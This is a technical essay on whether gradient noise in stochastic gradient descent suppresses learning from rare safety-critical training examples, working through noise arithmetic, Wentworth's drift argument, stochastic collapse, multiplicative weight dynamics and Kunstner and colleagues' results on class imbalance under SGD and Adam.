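# Whether gradient noise suppresses learning from rare safety-critical training examples

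## What happens when a training example is rare

Gradient noise is the random error in each update to a neural network during training. It arises because each update uses only a small random sample of the training data. Some theory suggests that this error makes it harder for a network to learn anything that appears in only a few examples. That would matter for safety because much of what people want from a careful AI system concerns rare situations.

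In one hypothetical case, a chatbot answers questions about medicines. Nearly everyone who asks for the maximum dose of a common painkiller is a patient, a parent or a nurse, and should get a straight answer. Very occasionally, the message also hints that the writer means to harm themselves, and the chatbot should then withhold the number and direct them to help. In a second case, which concerns taste, developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers. Most people prefer an answer laid out as a table, but a few use screen readers, which read text aloud, and prefer plain sentences. Suppose each of these rare cases makes up one in 10,000 of the relevant training examples.

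### Loss, gradient and batch

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have billions of them. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word), so confident mistakes cost a lot. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A small move against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes this procedure, gradient descent, as

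$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \nabla L(\theta_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the average loss over the training data, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes.

Full-batch training, which computes the gradient on all the data at every step, is far too slow for large datasets. Developers instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the average gradient of a random batch of $B$ examples at each step. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) describes how this batch gradient relates to the true gradient, the one computed on all the data. The two are equal on average over random draws. The variance of the batch gradient is $\Sigma/B$, where $\Sigma$ is the variance of the gradients of single examples, so doubling the batch size halves the variance.

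Gradient noise has an average of zero, so at any one setting of the parameters it favours no example over another. If it harms rare examples, it must do so indirectly.

### One example in 10,000

If the painkiller refusal has a share $p = 1/10{,}000$ and the batch size is $B = 256$, the chance that a batch contains at least one such example is $1-(1-p)^{256}$, which is about 2.5%, or one batch in 40.

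Call the example's gradient $g$ and suppose for now that it stays fixed. When the example does turn up, it is one of 256 in the average, so it contributes $g/256$. Its mean contribution per step is only $pg$, or $g/10{,}000$. The network typically gets nothing for dozens of steps and then a push 39 times the average one. The standard deviation of the contribution is

$$|g|\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{B}} \approx 0.000625\,|g|$$

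against a mean of $0.0001\,|g|$. In a single step, then, the noise is about 6.25 times the signal.

The "gradient noise scale" defined by McCandlish and colleagues gives the same figure. In its simplified form, it is the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Dividing it by the batch size gives the squared ratio of noise to signal. For the refusal's contribution alone, the noise scale is $(1-p)/p$, or 9,999 examples. Dividing that by the batch size of 256 and taking the square root gives 6.25.

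Ordinary training is also noisy. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the noise scale in more than 400 training runs, including language models of up to a billion parameters. In the well-tuned language runs, it ended up between roughly half a million and a million tokens, while batches ranged from about 130,000 to 2 million tokens. These figures imply that the noise in one step was between half and three times the signal for the whole gradient. The refusal's share of the gradient has a worse signal-to-noise ratio, though not drastically worse.

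Over many steps the errors mostly cancel. After $T$ steps the accumulated signal is $Tp|g|$, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of $T$. The ratio of noise to signal is then about $1/\sqrt{TBp}$, where $TBp$ is the expected number of rare examples seen so far.

| Steps | Rare examples seen (expected) | Noise as a share of signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 625% |
| 39 | 1 | 100% |
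| 1,000 | 26 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 256 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 2,560 | 2% |

In this calculation, the ratio of noise to signal depends mainly on how many rare examples the network has seen. For a given count, the batch size and the share of rare examples matter little. At a share of one in 10,000, a very large pretraining corpus contains many rare examples, but a fine-tuning set (the smaller, later dataset that developers use to shape behaviour) might contain only two. After two examples, the noise is still 71% of the signal.

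### Where the calculation can fail

The arithmetic assumes independent draws, which is a little pessimistic. Developers usually shuffle the data and use each example exactly once per pass. If the gradient stays fixed, the errors then cancel completely by the end of the pass. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes the resulting noise as anti-correlated in time. This makes the parameters fluctuate much less in directions where the loss is nearly flat, while the usual results still hold where it curves steeply.

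The fixed gradient is a bigger assumption, because $g$ changes with every update and shrinks as the network fits the example. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the best available check in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted documents at known points. A coin flip decided which document from each matched pair to insert, and they compared the results with the institute's own run on otherwise identical data. A single exposure among 12.2 million chunks of text made a new document's tokens about 2% more probable on average. For scientific papers inserted between one and 32 times, the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures. A fixed gradient would produce roughly this result, though the evidence covers only that range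 and one fairly small model.

The calculation also assumes that the network forgets nothing between exposures, which Banaei and colleagues found to be false.

Finally, it assumes that no other data push the parameters in the opposite direction. The two invented cases differ here. The message that calls for a refusal contains a cue, the hint of self-harm, so a network can learn to treat it differently from the other 9,999. The screen-reader preference may come with no cue. If nothing in the prompt shows who is asking, the other comparisons push the same parameters in the opposite direction and outweigh it, and more training only reinforces that outcome. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the best possible model would give the plain answer a one-in-10,000 chance of being preferred, which accurately describes the data. That preference is not underlearned, if the word means that a network fits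 an example later, less well or less durably than one would expect from the loss function and the number of exposures. The fault, if there is one, lies in the choice of loss or in what information the data include about people.

### Rare, atypical, mislabelled, safety-critical

People often run these four together, and the evidence on one does not carry over to the others.

An example is rare if examples of its kind make up a very small share of the data. It is atypical if it shares few useful features with the rest of the data, even if its kind is common. For instance, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, describe a photograph of a lobster half hidden by clutter as atypical, even when lobsters are as common as any other class in the dataset. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) adds that atypical examples are valid members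 of the data's distribution, unlike outliers, which come from a different one.

The painkiller refusal is rare but probably not very atypical. A typical training set contains many other refusals and many other messages from people in distress, and the network can reuse what it learns from them. Banaei and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Papers from the preprint site arXiv that they never inserted into the training data still became more probable, by 0.042 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms), apparently because the run contained other arXiv papers. Inserting a paper once added only 0.023. The other arXiv papers had the advantage of volume, at some 61 million tokens, but a rare example with many related examples benefits from the same advantage.

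A mislabelled example has the wrong answer attached, such as a crab filed under "lobster", or a vote for the plain answer from someone who clicked the wrong button. In the training data, that vote looks the same as one from a screen-reader user who prefers the plain answer. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) built image datasets in which 20% of examples were atypical and another 20% had shuffled labels. With plain training, the network gave both groups similarly low probabilities, and by the end those scores could not distinguish them. When the researchers added extra data in the form of flipped or cropped copies of the images, the atypical group improved markedly, while the mislabelled group stayed near the bottom for most of training. The distinction matters because the usual remedy for atypical examples is to give them more weight, whereas mislabelled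 ones are usually corrected or removed. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) reports the same difficulty in sparse regions of the data, where the examples alone may not show which are atypical and which are mislabelled.

Whether an example is safety-critical depends on how much harm a mistake would cause, not on how often similar examples appear. Refusals of obviously dangerous requests can be common in safety training data, and most rare examples are harmless trivia.

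### Three senses of "underlearned"

A network may fail to fit the example, so its loss on that example stays high. It may also fit the example without generalizing, so it declines the exact painkiller messages in the training set but answers a reworded one. Or it may fit the example at first and then stop fitting it as training continues.

The first two can occur together. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier trained on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water. The classifier got only 48% of land birds over water right even among its own training images, compared with over 97% for the two common groups. On new images, its accuracy on land birds over water fell to 36%. Accuracy dropped about 12 points between training and test for both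 uncommon groups, and less than 1.5 points for the common ones. The uncommon groups are far less rare than one in 10,000, and their backgrounds mislead the classifier, so these results are more useful for illustrating the distinction than for predicting anything about refusals.

Fitting without generalizing is close to what researchers call memorization, where the network gets an example right only because that example was in the training set. Li and colleagues give a standard score for memorization, which they credit to Feldman. The score is the probability that a model trained with the example predicts its label correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. A network may still have learned something general from an example with a high score, since a memorized example may also help with others like it.

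For the third sense, Banaei and colleagues scored their documents at 24 points during the training run. Documents from the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, while those inserted after update 20,000 kept up to 82%. A model can also retain part of a fact it can no longer state. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), facts that a model could no longer state after later training kept about 69% of the log-probability gain from when it first learned them. Most of the wrong answers gave the newest fact, so it had often displaced the older ones without erasing them.

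### Why the average loss hides the failure

Suppose the painkiller refusal is one training example in 10,000, and a model has a loss of 7.0 on it and 2.0 on ordinary examples. The average loss is 2.0005, and nobody watching a training curve would notice the difference. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* about a 99-to-1 split, where the rare examples are a hundred times more common than the refusal and slow progress on them still need not affect the average loss much.

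Ordinary testing also tends to miss rare cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If a type of case makes up one in 10,000 queries, a random test set of 1,000 queries has less than a 10% chance of including even one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures in use as the number of queries times the failure rate, on the simplifying assumption that queries are independent. At a billion queries a day, a model that mishandles a tenth of these one-in-10,000 cases would be expected to fail on them 10,000 times a day.

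Safety-critical cases can also be as rare as one in 10,000 in actual use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the share in any training set may differ. Besides measuring ordinary traffic, OpenAI built a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. Its automated graders scored the earlier GPT-5 model at 27% compliance with the desired behaviour and the updated one at 92%. Because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, these scores don't measure compliance in everyday use. But even a 65-point improvement on one message in 10,000 would raise average compliance across all messages by less than 0.01 percentage points.

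### Three accounts of rare examples

On the noise account, gradient noise itself suppresses learning from rare examples, because SGD tends to drift towards parameter settings where the noise is low. John Wentworth derived this tendency in the 2021 essay *SGD's Bias*. On the weak-signal account, networks learn rare examples slowly because those examples contribute so little to the average gradient, with or without noise. On a third view, large models learn rare data readily, and must do so to perform well, because the many rare kinds together make up a sizeable part of real data.

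The first two accounts predict different results for full-batch training, which has no sampling noise. If rare examples lag just as far behind there, that noise cannot be the cause.

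## The case that noise steers training away from rare examples

Gradient noise averages to zero at any one setting of the parameters, so the argument that it steers training depends on the amount of noise varying between settings. *SGD's Bias* opens with the intuition that a part of the network must help consistently to survive, because one that helps only sometimes will be lost on the occasions when it doesn't help. A part that responds to hints of self-harm in questions about painkillers, and matters for one example in 10,000, looks like an obvious candidate to be lost.

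Wentworth was mainly interested in whether SGD favours modular networks. Applying the argument to rare examples takes an extra step, which is weaker than the rest of the argument.

### How random steps add up to a drift

With a learning rate of $\eta$ and batches of $n$ examples, each SGD step has a predictable part, $-\eta\nabla L$, and a random part with variance $\eta^2\Sigma(\theta)/n$, where $\Sigma(\theta)$ is the gradient variance at the current parameters $\theta$. Wentworth treats the random parts as Brownian motion, the jittery path of a pollen grain that water molecules knock about. The justification is the central limit theorem: the sum of many small, roughly independent steps follows a normal distribution, almost whatever the single steps look like. If each step counts as $\eta$ units of time, SGD becomes

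$$d\theta = -\nabla L\,dt + \sqrt{\tfrac{\eta}{n}\Sigma(\theta)}\;dW$$

where $W$ is standard Brownian motion.

The argument depends on $\Sigma$ varying with $\theta$. Suppose the water is warmer at one end of the dish. Molecules knock the grain about more at the warm end, so it leaves there sooner than it leaves the cool end. After a while the grain is more likely to be at the cool end, although no force pulls it there.

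To make this precise, imagine a great many training runs and let $p(\theta)$ be the density of runs at each parameter setting. The Fokker-Planck equation describes how this density changes:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot\big[\nabla L\,p + \nabla\cdot(Dp)\big], \qquad D = \frac{\eta}{2n}\Sigma$$

Applying the product rule to the last term gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot\big[(\nabla L + \nabla\cdot D)\,p + D\nabla p\big]$$

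The term $D\nabla p$ is ordinary spreading out. The term $\nabla\cdot D$ is added to $\nabla L$ and moves probability towards lower noise, just as $\nabla L$ moves it towards lower loss. This extra drift is $-\frac{\eta}{2n}\nabla\cdot\Sigma$, so doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles it.

Where the loss is flat, the probability density $p$ stops changing once its product with the diffusion coefficient, $Dp$, is the same everywhere, at least in one dimension or when the noise is equal in all directions. A region with four times the noise variance of another then has a quarter of its probability density.

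Where the loss slopes, $D$ is usually too small for the drift from noise to outweigh the slope. But the noise account is most plausible for an example that makes up one in 10,000 of the data, because such an example adds so little slope that even a weak drift might outweigh it.

### Byrnes's objection

In the comments under *SGD's Bias*, Steven Byrnes argued that the effect is more subtle than Wentworth suggested. He agreed that particles gather at the cool end when temperature is uneven, but doubted that they gather when noise is uneven for other reasons. His example was a room with a large pile of rocks in it. Air molecules that wander deep into the pile take a long time to come out, yet the concentration of air is the same in the pile as in the open room, as thermodynamics requires when the temperature is constant. So slow movement alone doesn't make particles gather. Byrnes also wondered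 whether it matters if the noise level depends on where a random step starts or where it ends.

Wentworth replied with a simpler model. A walker moves along a line of numbered positions, leaves position $k$ at a rate $\lambda_k$, and is equally likely to go left or right. The probabilities settle when the flows between neighbouring positions balance:

$$p_k\lambda_k = p_{k-1}\lambda_{k-1}$$

The walker therefore spends more time at positions it leaves slowly. The rock pile is different because molecules enter the pores as slowly as they leave them. Byrnes accepted this.

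The walker is also the better model of SGD, because SGD computes its gradient at the current parameters before it moves, so the noise in each step depends on where the step starts.

Wentworth added that uneven noise makes the parameters more likely than not to move in one direction, but need not move them that way on average. He compared this to a bettor who maximizes expected winnings on every bet and goes broke with probability 1, even though the expected winnings grow without limit.

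Byrnes had also asked for experimental evidence, and Wentworth had little to offer, but a clean test now exists. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained very simple networks to reproduce their input from noisy labels. The smallest network multiplies its input by two weights, so any pair whose product is 1 is a perfect solution. These pairs form a curve along which the loss is flat, but the expected squared gradient varies, from 17 at (2, ½) to 8 at (1, 1), for example. SGD quickly reached the curve, then moved slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the two points where the expected squared gradient is smallest. In larger linear networks, the trained weights also depended on the label noise in a way that closely matched the theory's predictions.

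This is good evidence that the drift exists, but weaker evidence that noise steers training away from rare examples. Every solution on the curve computes the same function, so the noise changed the network's internal arrangement without removing anything it had learned.

### A penalty on disagreement between examples

A second line of theory reaches a similar conclusion without Brownian motion. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, asked what loss function SGD follows on average once one allows for the size of its steps. Their method, backward error analysis, looks for a modified loss whose smooth downhill path ends where the average run of SGD ends after one pass through the data. For $N$ training examples and a batch size of $B$, they found

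$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2 + \frac{N-B}{N-1}\,\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\Gamma$$

where $\Gamma$ is the total gradient variance, the mean squared distance between single-example gradients and their average. The middle term also applies to full-batch training. The last one applies only to SGD, and it penalizes settings where examples disagree about which way to go.

In one dimension, this penalty pushes in the same direction as Wentworth's drift, with half the strength, but it shifts the average path, whereas Wentworth's drift concerns where runs spend their time. Smith and colleagues doubt that the noise behaves like Brownian motion, because it cancels to first order in the learning rate over a pass that uses each example once.

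They tested the two views against each other by taking several small steps on the same batch before moving to the next, which leaves the Brownian noise level unchanged but shrinks the penalty. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with 16. Adding the penalty directly to the loss, at a learning rate too low to produce much of it naturally, raised test accuracy. The best strength for the added penalty was $2^{-6}$, which was also the best learning rate for ordinary SGD. The main weakness is that the mathematics assumes the learning rate times the number of batches per pass is small, an assumption they call an extreme approximation.

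Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) later built on the same formula in *Neural Thermodynamics*, where they call the extra terms an entropy and the push they produce an entropic force. When they trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, and cut the learning rate after 100 passes through the data, the gradients grew. This would make sense if the higher learning rate had been holding the gradients down, but would be odd if training only ever lowered the loss.

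The result most favourable to the noise account comes from Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They built two-dimensional loss landscapes by drawing 30 functions, with repeats, from a pool of 30 and averaging them. By chance, unusual functions sometimes create a minimum in the training loss that the full pool lacks. In the landscape they show, this false minimum was deeper and broader than the better one, but gradient variance around it was high, and SGD settled in the better minimum. SGD's average test loss was about 5.3, compared with roughly 11 or more for full-batch training, with or without added noise that did not depend on the data.

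So gradient noise can lead training away from parameters where a few unusual samples make the training loss lower. This helps when those samples are flukes. It would be harmful if they were the painkiller refusals, and SGD can't distinguish the two cases. However, the example has only two parameters, and its functions conflict, so no parameter setting suits all of them.

### Stochastic collapse

Noise can also keep parameters in regions that the average gradient would push them out of. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from invariant sets, regions of parameter space that SGD can never leave once it enters, whatever the data, batch size or learning rate.

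If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, and the neuron outputs zero for zero input, then no example produces any gradient on those weights and they stay at zero. Similarly, two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates and stay identical.

Training from a random start will not land exactly on such a set, but it may be drawn towards one. For a single parameter with an invariant set at zero, Chen and colleagues prove that the set attracts nearby runs if

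$$L''(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}D''(0) > 0$$

and does not if the sum is negative. $L''(0)$ is the curvature of the loss. When it is negative, zero is a local maximum and the average gradient pushes the parameter away. $D''(0)$ measures how fast the noise grows with distance from zero. If it grows fast enough, the parameter ends up at zero even though the loss is lower on both sides.

Ganguli (2023), a co-author of the paper, compares this to a freezing mountaintop between two hot valleys in the talk *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*. The heat keeps knocking a particle around until it happens to reach the top, where it is too cold to move.

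Chen and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and found large clusters of neurons in some layers with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. In VGG-16, the fraction of independent neurons in each layer dropped sharply where layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, which suggests that noise was removing spare capacity. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. So did staying longer at a high learning rate, and networks that did so reached better test accuracy once the rate came down. Batch size had complicated effects, whereas in the theory smaller batches should simply have increased the collapse, because $D$ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

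None of these experiments tested rare examples. The connection comes from the paper's analysis of a two-layer linear network that learns several patterns of different strengths, where a pattern's strength is how much it contributes to the average relationship between inputs and outputs. While the learning rate stays at $\eta$, a network with noise of amplitude $\zeta$ cannot learn a pattern whose strength is below $\eta\zeta^2/2$. A pattern present in one example in 10,000 is 10,000 times weaker than an equally vivid pattern present in every example, so if the noise stays the same size, the rare pattern falls below the threshold first.

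That condition is questionable. Chen and colleagues assumed a form for the noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the data. In the networks studied there, the noise affecting a pattern peaks shortly before the network has fully learned it, then fades. SGD took longer than full-batch gradient descent but learned the patterns in the same order, strongest first. When the labels contained no noise, SGD also reached the same solution. On this analysis, noise delays the learning of weak patterns and could prevent it permanently only if the noise never faded.

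### From low variance to ignored examples

Suppose a network already handles ordinary painkiller questions perfectly, so they produce no gradient. Messages that call for a refusal make up a share $p$ of the data, and each still produces a gradient $g$. The total gradient variance is then $p(1-p)\|g\|^2$. Fitting the refusals perfectly would remove this variance, while ignoring them would leave it in place permanently.

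In this case, a bias towards low variance favours learning the rare example. More generally, Smith and colleagues note that when a model can fit every training example, the modified loss has the same global minima as the original.

Rarity also fails to tip the balance in the way the noise account needs. Let $\ell$ be the network's excess loss on each refusal. When $p$ is small, the refusals add approximately

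$$p\left(\ell + \frac{\eta}{4B}\|g\|^2\right)$$

to the modified loss. The share $p$ multiplies both terms. The variance penalty could still create an obstacle, if $\|g\|$ has to rise before it falls, as it must when the network starts near a dead neuron. But the same obstacle would then stop a group that makes up one in 100 of the data. All that rarity does in this formula is make the slope shallower, and that is the weak-signal account.

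The argument changes if learning the refusal makes the gradients of *other* examples more varied. For instance, the part of the network that detects self-harm might also respond erratically to ordinary messages about pain. The added variance $V$ incurs a penalty of $\frac{\eta}{4B}V$. The benefit of learning the refusal shrinks with $p$, but this penalty doesn't.

With the learning rate of $2^{-6}$ and batch size of 32 that Smith and colleagues used for their image classifier, the coefficient $\frac{\eta}{4B}$ is 1/8,192. If learning the refusal cuts its loss from 7.0 to 2.0, and the refusal makes up one in 10,000 training examples, the average loss falls by 0.0005. The penalty cancels that gain once $V$ exceeds about 4. At a share of one in 100, $V$ would have to exceed about 410. None of these papers measures $V$ for a rare example, so nobody yet knows whether the penalty would cancel the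 gain for a real refusal.

Language models are also more exposed to this problem than image classifiers that fit their whole training set. No model can predict every next word, so ordinary text keeps producing gradients however long training continues. The guarantee about shared minima therefore does not apply, and the background noise never fades.

### A weight that grows on average and dies out

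In this invented case, noise does suppress a rare example. Suppose the network can learn the painkiller refusal only by increasing a particular weight, which starts near zero. Close to an invariant set, each update is roughly proportional to the weight, so each step multiplies it by some factor. With batches of 100, a one-in-10,000 example turns up in about 1% of steps. Those steps multiply the weight by $1+u$, and all others multiply it by $1-v$ because increasing it makes ordinary answers slightly worse.

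Let $u = 4$ and $v = 0.02$. In a typical run of 100 steps, the weight grows fivefold once and shrinks by 2% 99 times:

$$5 \times 0.98^{99} \approx 0.68$$

With gradient noise, the weight loses about a third of its size every 100 steps and eventually shrinks toward zero. Full-batch training on the same data at the same learning rate differs only in that it removes this noise, by averaging the gradients before applying them. The weight then grows by a factor of 1.0202 per step and is more than seven times as large after 100 steps.

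The discrepancy arises because the changes compound. The mean growth per step is

$$0.01 \times 4 - 0.99 \times 0.02 = +0.0202$$

but the typical run depends on the mean of the logarithm:

$$0.01\ln 5 + 0.99\ln 0.98 = -0.0039$$

*SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) proved that a weight of this kind dies out if the mean logarithm of the factors is negative. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2023) proved that, for any distribution of the factors, the weight dies out if and only if this mean is negative.

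Averages mislead here for the same reason they mislead Wentworth's bettor. After 1,000 steps, about one run in five has sampled enough rare examples for the weight to exceed its starting value. After 10,000 steps, only about one in 100 has. The weights in those few runs grow so large that the average over all runs keeps rising. In a starker example from the 2021 paper, each step sets the weight to exactly zero with probability one half, yet the average still grows exponentially.

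The outcome depends heavily on the learning rate. At a tenth of the original rate, $u$ is 0.4 and $v$ is 0.002. The mean logarithm is then +0.0014, and 1,000 steps, which apply the same total push as 100 did at the original rate, multiply the weight by four. The mean logarithm changes sign at about 63% of the original rate.

| Case | Mean growth per step | Mean log growth | Gaussian estimate of log growth | What happens |
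|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u=4$, $v=0.02$ | +0.0202 | −0.0039 | −0.060 | Dies out |
| $u=0.4$, $v=0.002$ | +0.0020 | +0.0014 | +0.0012 | Survives |
| $u=4$, $v=0$ | +0.0400 | +0.0161 | −0.039 | Survives |

Developers usually lower the learning rate late in training, which may be too late to help. After 10,000 steps at the original rate, the typical weight has shrunk by a factor of about $10^{17}$. At a tenth of that rate, it would need about 28,000 steps to get back to where it started. Chen and colleagues describe the same effect in their linear network, where patterns that have spent longer near zero take longer to escape once the rate drops. The refusal would then be underlearned, meaning that the network would fit it late, or never if training ended first.

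It is unclear how often this happens in real training. A single update that multiplies a weight by five is very large. In the 2021 paper by Ziyin and colleagues, a toy network with two weights was trained on a label that was −1 half the time and 2 the other half. All 1,000 runs got stuck at zero with a learning rate of 0.1, while all of them found the best solution at 0.001. But training broke down altogether at about 0.11, so 0.1 was already close to the limit. Ziyin and colleagues also warn that their constructions are toy examples far from practice.

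### Where the Gaussian approximation fails

In the last row of the table, $v = 0$, so no step shrinks the weight and it cannot decay to zero, however rare the examples are. Noise can suppress the refusal in this model only if ordinary examples shrink the weight at least slightly.

The Brownian motion approximation gives the wrong answer here because it keeps only the mean and variance of each step and treats the steps as normally distributed. The log growth is then the mean minus half the variance, which is what the condition of Chen and colleagues amounts to for a weight like this one. With $v = 0$ the estimate is −0.039, so the theory predicts that the weight shrinks towards zero. But a normal distribution with this mean and variance includes many steps that shrink the weight by 40% or more, and no real step does that, because the real steps are nearly always zero and occasionally a large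 increase.

The approximation also exaggerates the danger in the first case. It gets the sign right but overstates the rate of decay about fifteenfold, and it puts the changeover at 25% of the original learning rate instead of 63%. These errors arise because it in effect replaces $\ln(1+u)$ with $u - u^2/2$, which is too low for every positive $u$ and so understates how much a rare push helps. For $u = 4$, the true value is 1.61 and the substitute is −4. The approximation works well only when each push is small, as in the second row.

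This is a serious problem for the noise account because much of its theory uses this approximation. The central limit theorem applies only if many rare examples arrive while the parameters stay roughly constant. That condition fails when one batch in 40 contains a refusal and that batch moves the relevant weights a long way. A recent review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), reports that SGD noise in general often violates the theorem's assumptions. The modified loss has a related weakness. Smith and colleagues point out that if a few examples have extremely large gradients, the variance can be infinite, which leaves their penalty undefined.

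### Noise that helps, and optimizers other than SGD

Noise does not always act against weak patterns. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) reports a theoretical result in which SGD with a large learning rate learns a weak feature that many examples share, while SGD with a small learning rate leaves it close to its starting value. The proof assumes that the network's errors on examples with stronger features persist throughout training. In the growing-weight case, by contrast, the large learning rate drives the weight to zero, while the small one preserves it. The 2026 review likewise concludes that the preference for flatter or simpler solutions depends on the model.

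The choice of optimizer also matters. Developers train most language models with Adam or a variant of it, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) repeated the backward error analysis for Adam and found a different extra term, which involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of the sum of their squares. This term typically hinders the reduction of large gradients, but it can penalize them instead, depending on Adam's settings and the stage of training. The variance penalty that Smith and colleagues derived for SGD may therefore not apply to language models.

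The trap at zero may also be less of a problem under Adam. In 2021, Ziyin and colleagues ran experiments on a one-parameter problem similar to the growing-weight case. Without momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, Adam and a variant called AMSGrad both converged to the local maximum. With momentum, AMSGrad still converged there, but Adam escaped.

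## The case that the average gradient is too weak

Kunstner and colleagues illustrate the weak-signal account with a deliberately oversimplified model, which has no noise and gives every class its own parameter.

### One learning rate for every class

The loss on class $k$ is $w_k^2/2$, so the best value of each parameter is zero. The average loss weights each class by its share of the data, $p_k$. The gradient for $w_k$ is therefore $p_kw_k$, and after $t$ steps of full-batch training

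$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\eta p_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}$$

If the most common class makes up a tenth of the data and the learning rate $\eta$ is 10, the first step fits that class exactly. At the same learning rate, each step removes 0.01% of the error for a class that makes up one in 100,000 examples, so halving that error takes about 6,900 steps. For the painkiller refusal, which makes up one in 10,000 examples, it takes about 690 steps.

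Raising the learning rate hardly helps. Once $\eta p_k$ exceeds 2 for any class, each step overshoots by more than the current error, so the error grows. The most common class reaches that limit at a learning rate of 20, so the rare classes can learn at most twice as fast.

Sign descent avoids the problem by using only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moving every parameter by the same amount. A class's share changes the size of its gradient but not the sign, so in this model all classes improve at the same speed. However, fixed-size steps overshoot near the solution, so the parameters oscillate unless the learning rate falls. Kunstner and colleagues use sign descent as a simplified stand-in for Adam, which also cancels most of the effect of $p_k$ by scaling each step.

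In this model, gradient descent learns the rare class late, but I would not call the class underlearned. When $\eta p_k$ is small, the error on class $k$ depends on $p_kt$, which is proportional to the number of examples of that class seen so far. At a given batch size, two classes therefore have roughly the same error after the same number of exposures. Real networks can do much worse on rare classes than this model predicts.

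### Rare tokens without scarcity or noise

Kunstner and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 Small with SGD and with Adam on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups. After 15,000 steps, its loss on the rarest tenth was still higher than before training began. Adam lowered the loss on all ten groups. The pattern was the same on held-out text.

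The model still saw the rare tokens many times. Under Zipf's law, a good approximation for language, the $k$th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. With this model's vocabulary of 50,608 tokens, those in the rarest tenth of the text would appear roughly two to five times per million tokens. Each batch held about 524,000 tokens, so a typical rare token would appear one to three times per batch and more than 10,000 times over the run, counting repeats. By the fixed-gradient arithmetic used earlier for the refusal, the noise should have averaged out to less than 1% of the signal. Too few exposures therefore can't explain why these tokens were underlearned.

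A weak gradient alone would not make the loss on rare tokens rise, either. Interference probably causes the rise. Early in training, the quickest way to lower the average loss is to make common tokens more probable everywhere, which makes rare ones less probable.

Kunstner and colleagues isolated the effect of common classes in an experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added 10,240 new classes of five images each, made by copying digits and adding a small barcode in the corner. With full-batch training, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half of the data, while Adam progressed on both halves. When they trained on the barcoded images alone, gradient descent reached negligible error within 200 steps. So gradient descent could easily learn the barcoded images, but the common classes prevented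 it from doing so.

The simple model suggests why. Removing the common classes only doubles each rare class's share of the data, but it cuts the largest class's share from about 5% to 0.01%, which raises the limit on the learning rate about 500-fold.

These runs had no sampling noise, and neither did similar ones on a one-layer transformer and a linear model, so rare classes can lag without it. Kunstner and colleagues did not measure whether noise makes the lag worse, but they found that upweighting rare classes can help SGD, as the weak-signal account predicts.

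### Examples with nothing in common

Class imbalance alone does not always slow gradient descent. Kunstner and colleagues point out that if all inputs are nearly orthogonal to one another, a linear model fits every class at the same speed, however unequal the class sizes. Each example then has its own direction in parameter space and the same weight in the average gradient. A model normally learns common classes quickly because their examples reinforce one another, but nearly orthogonal inputs remove that advantage.

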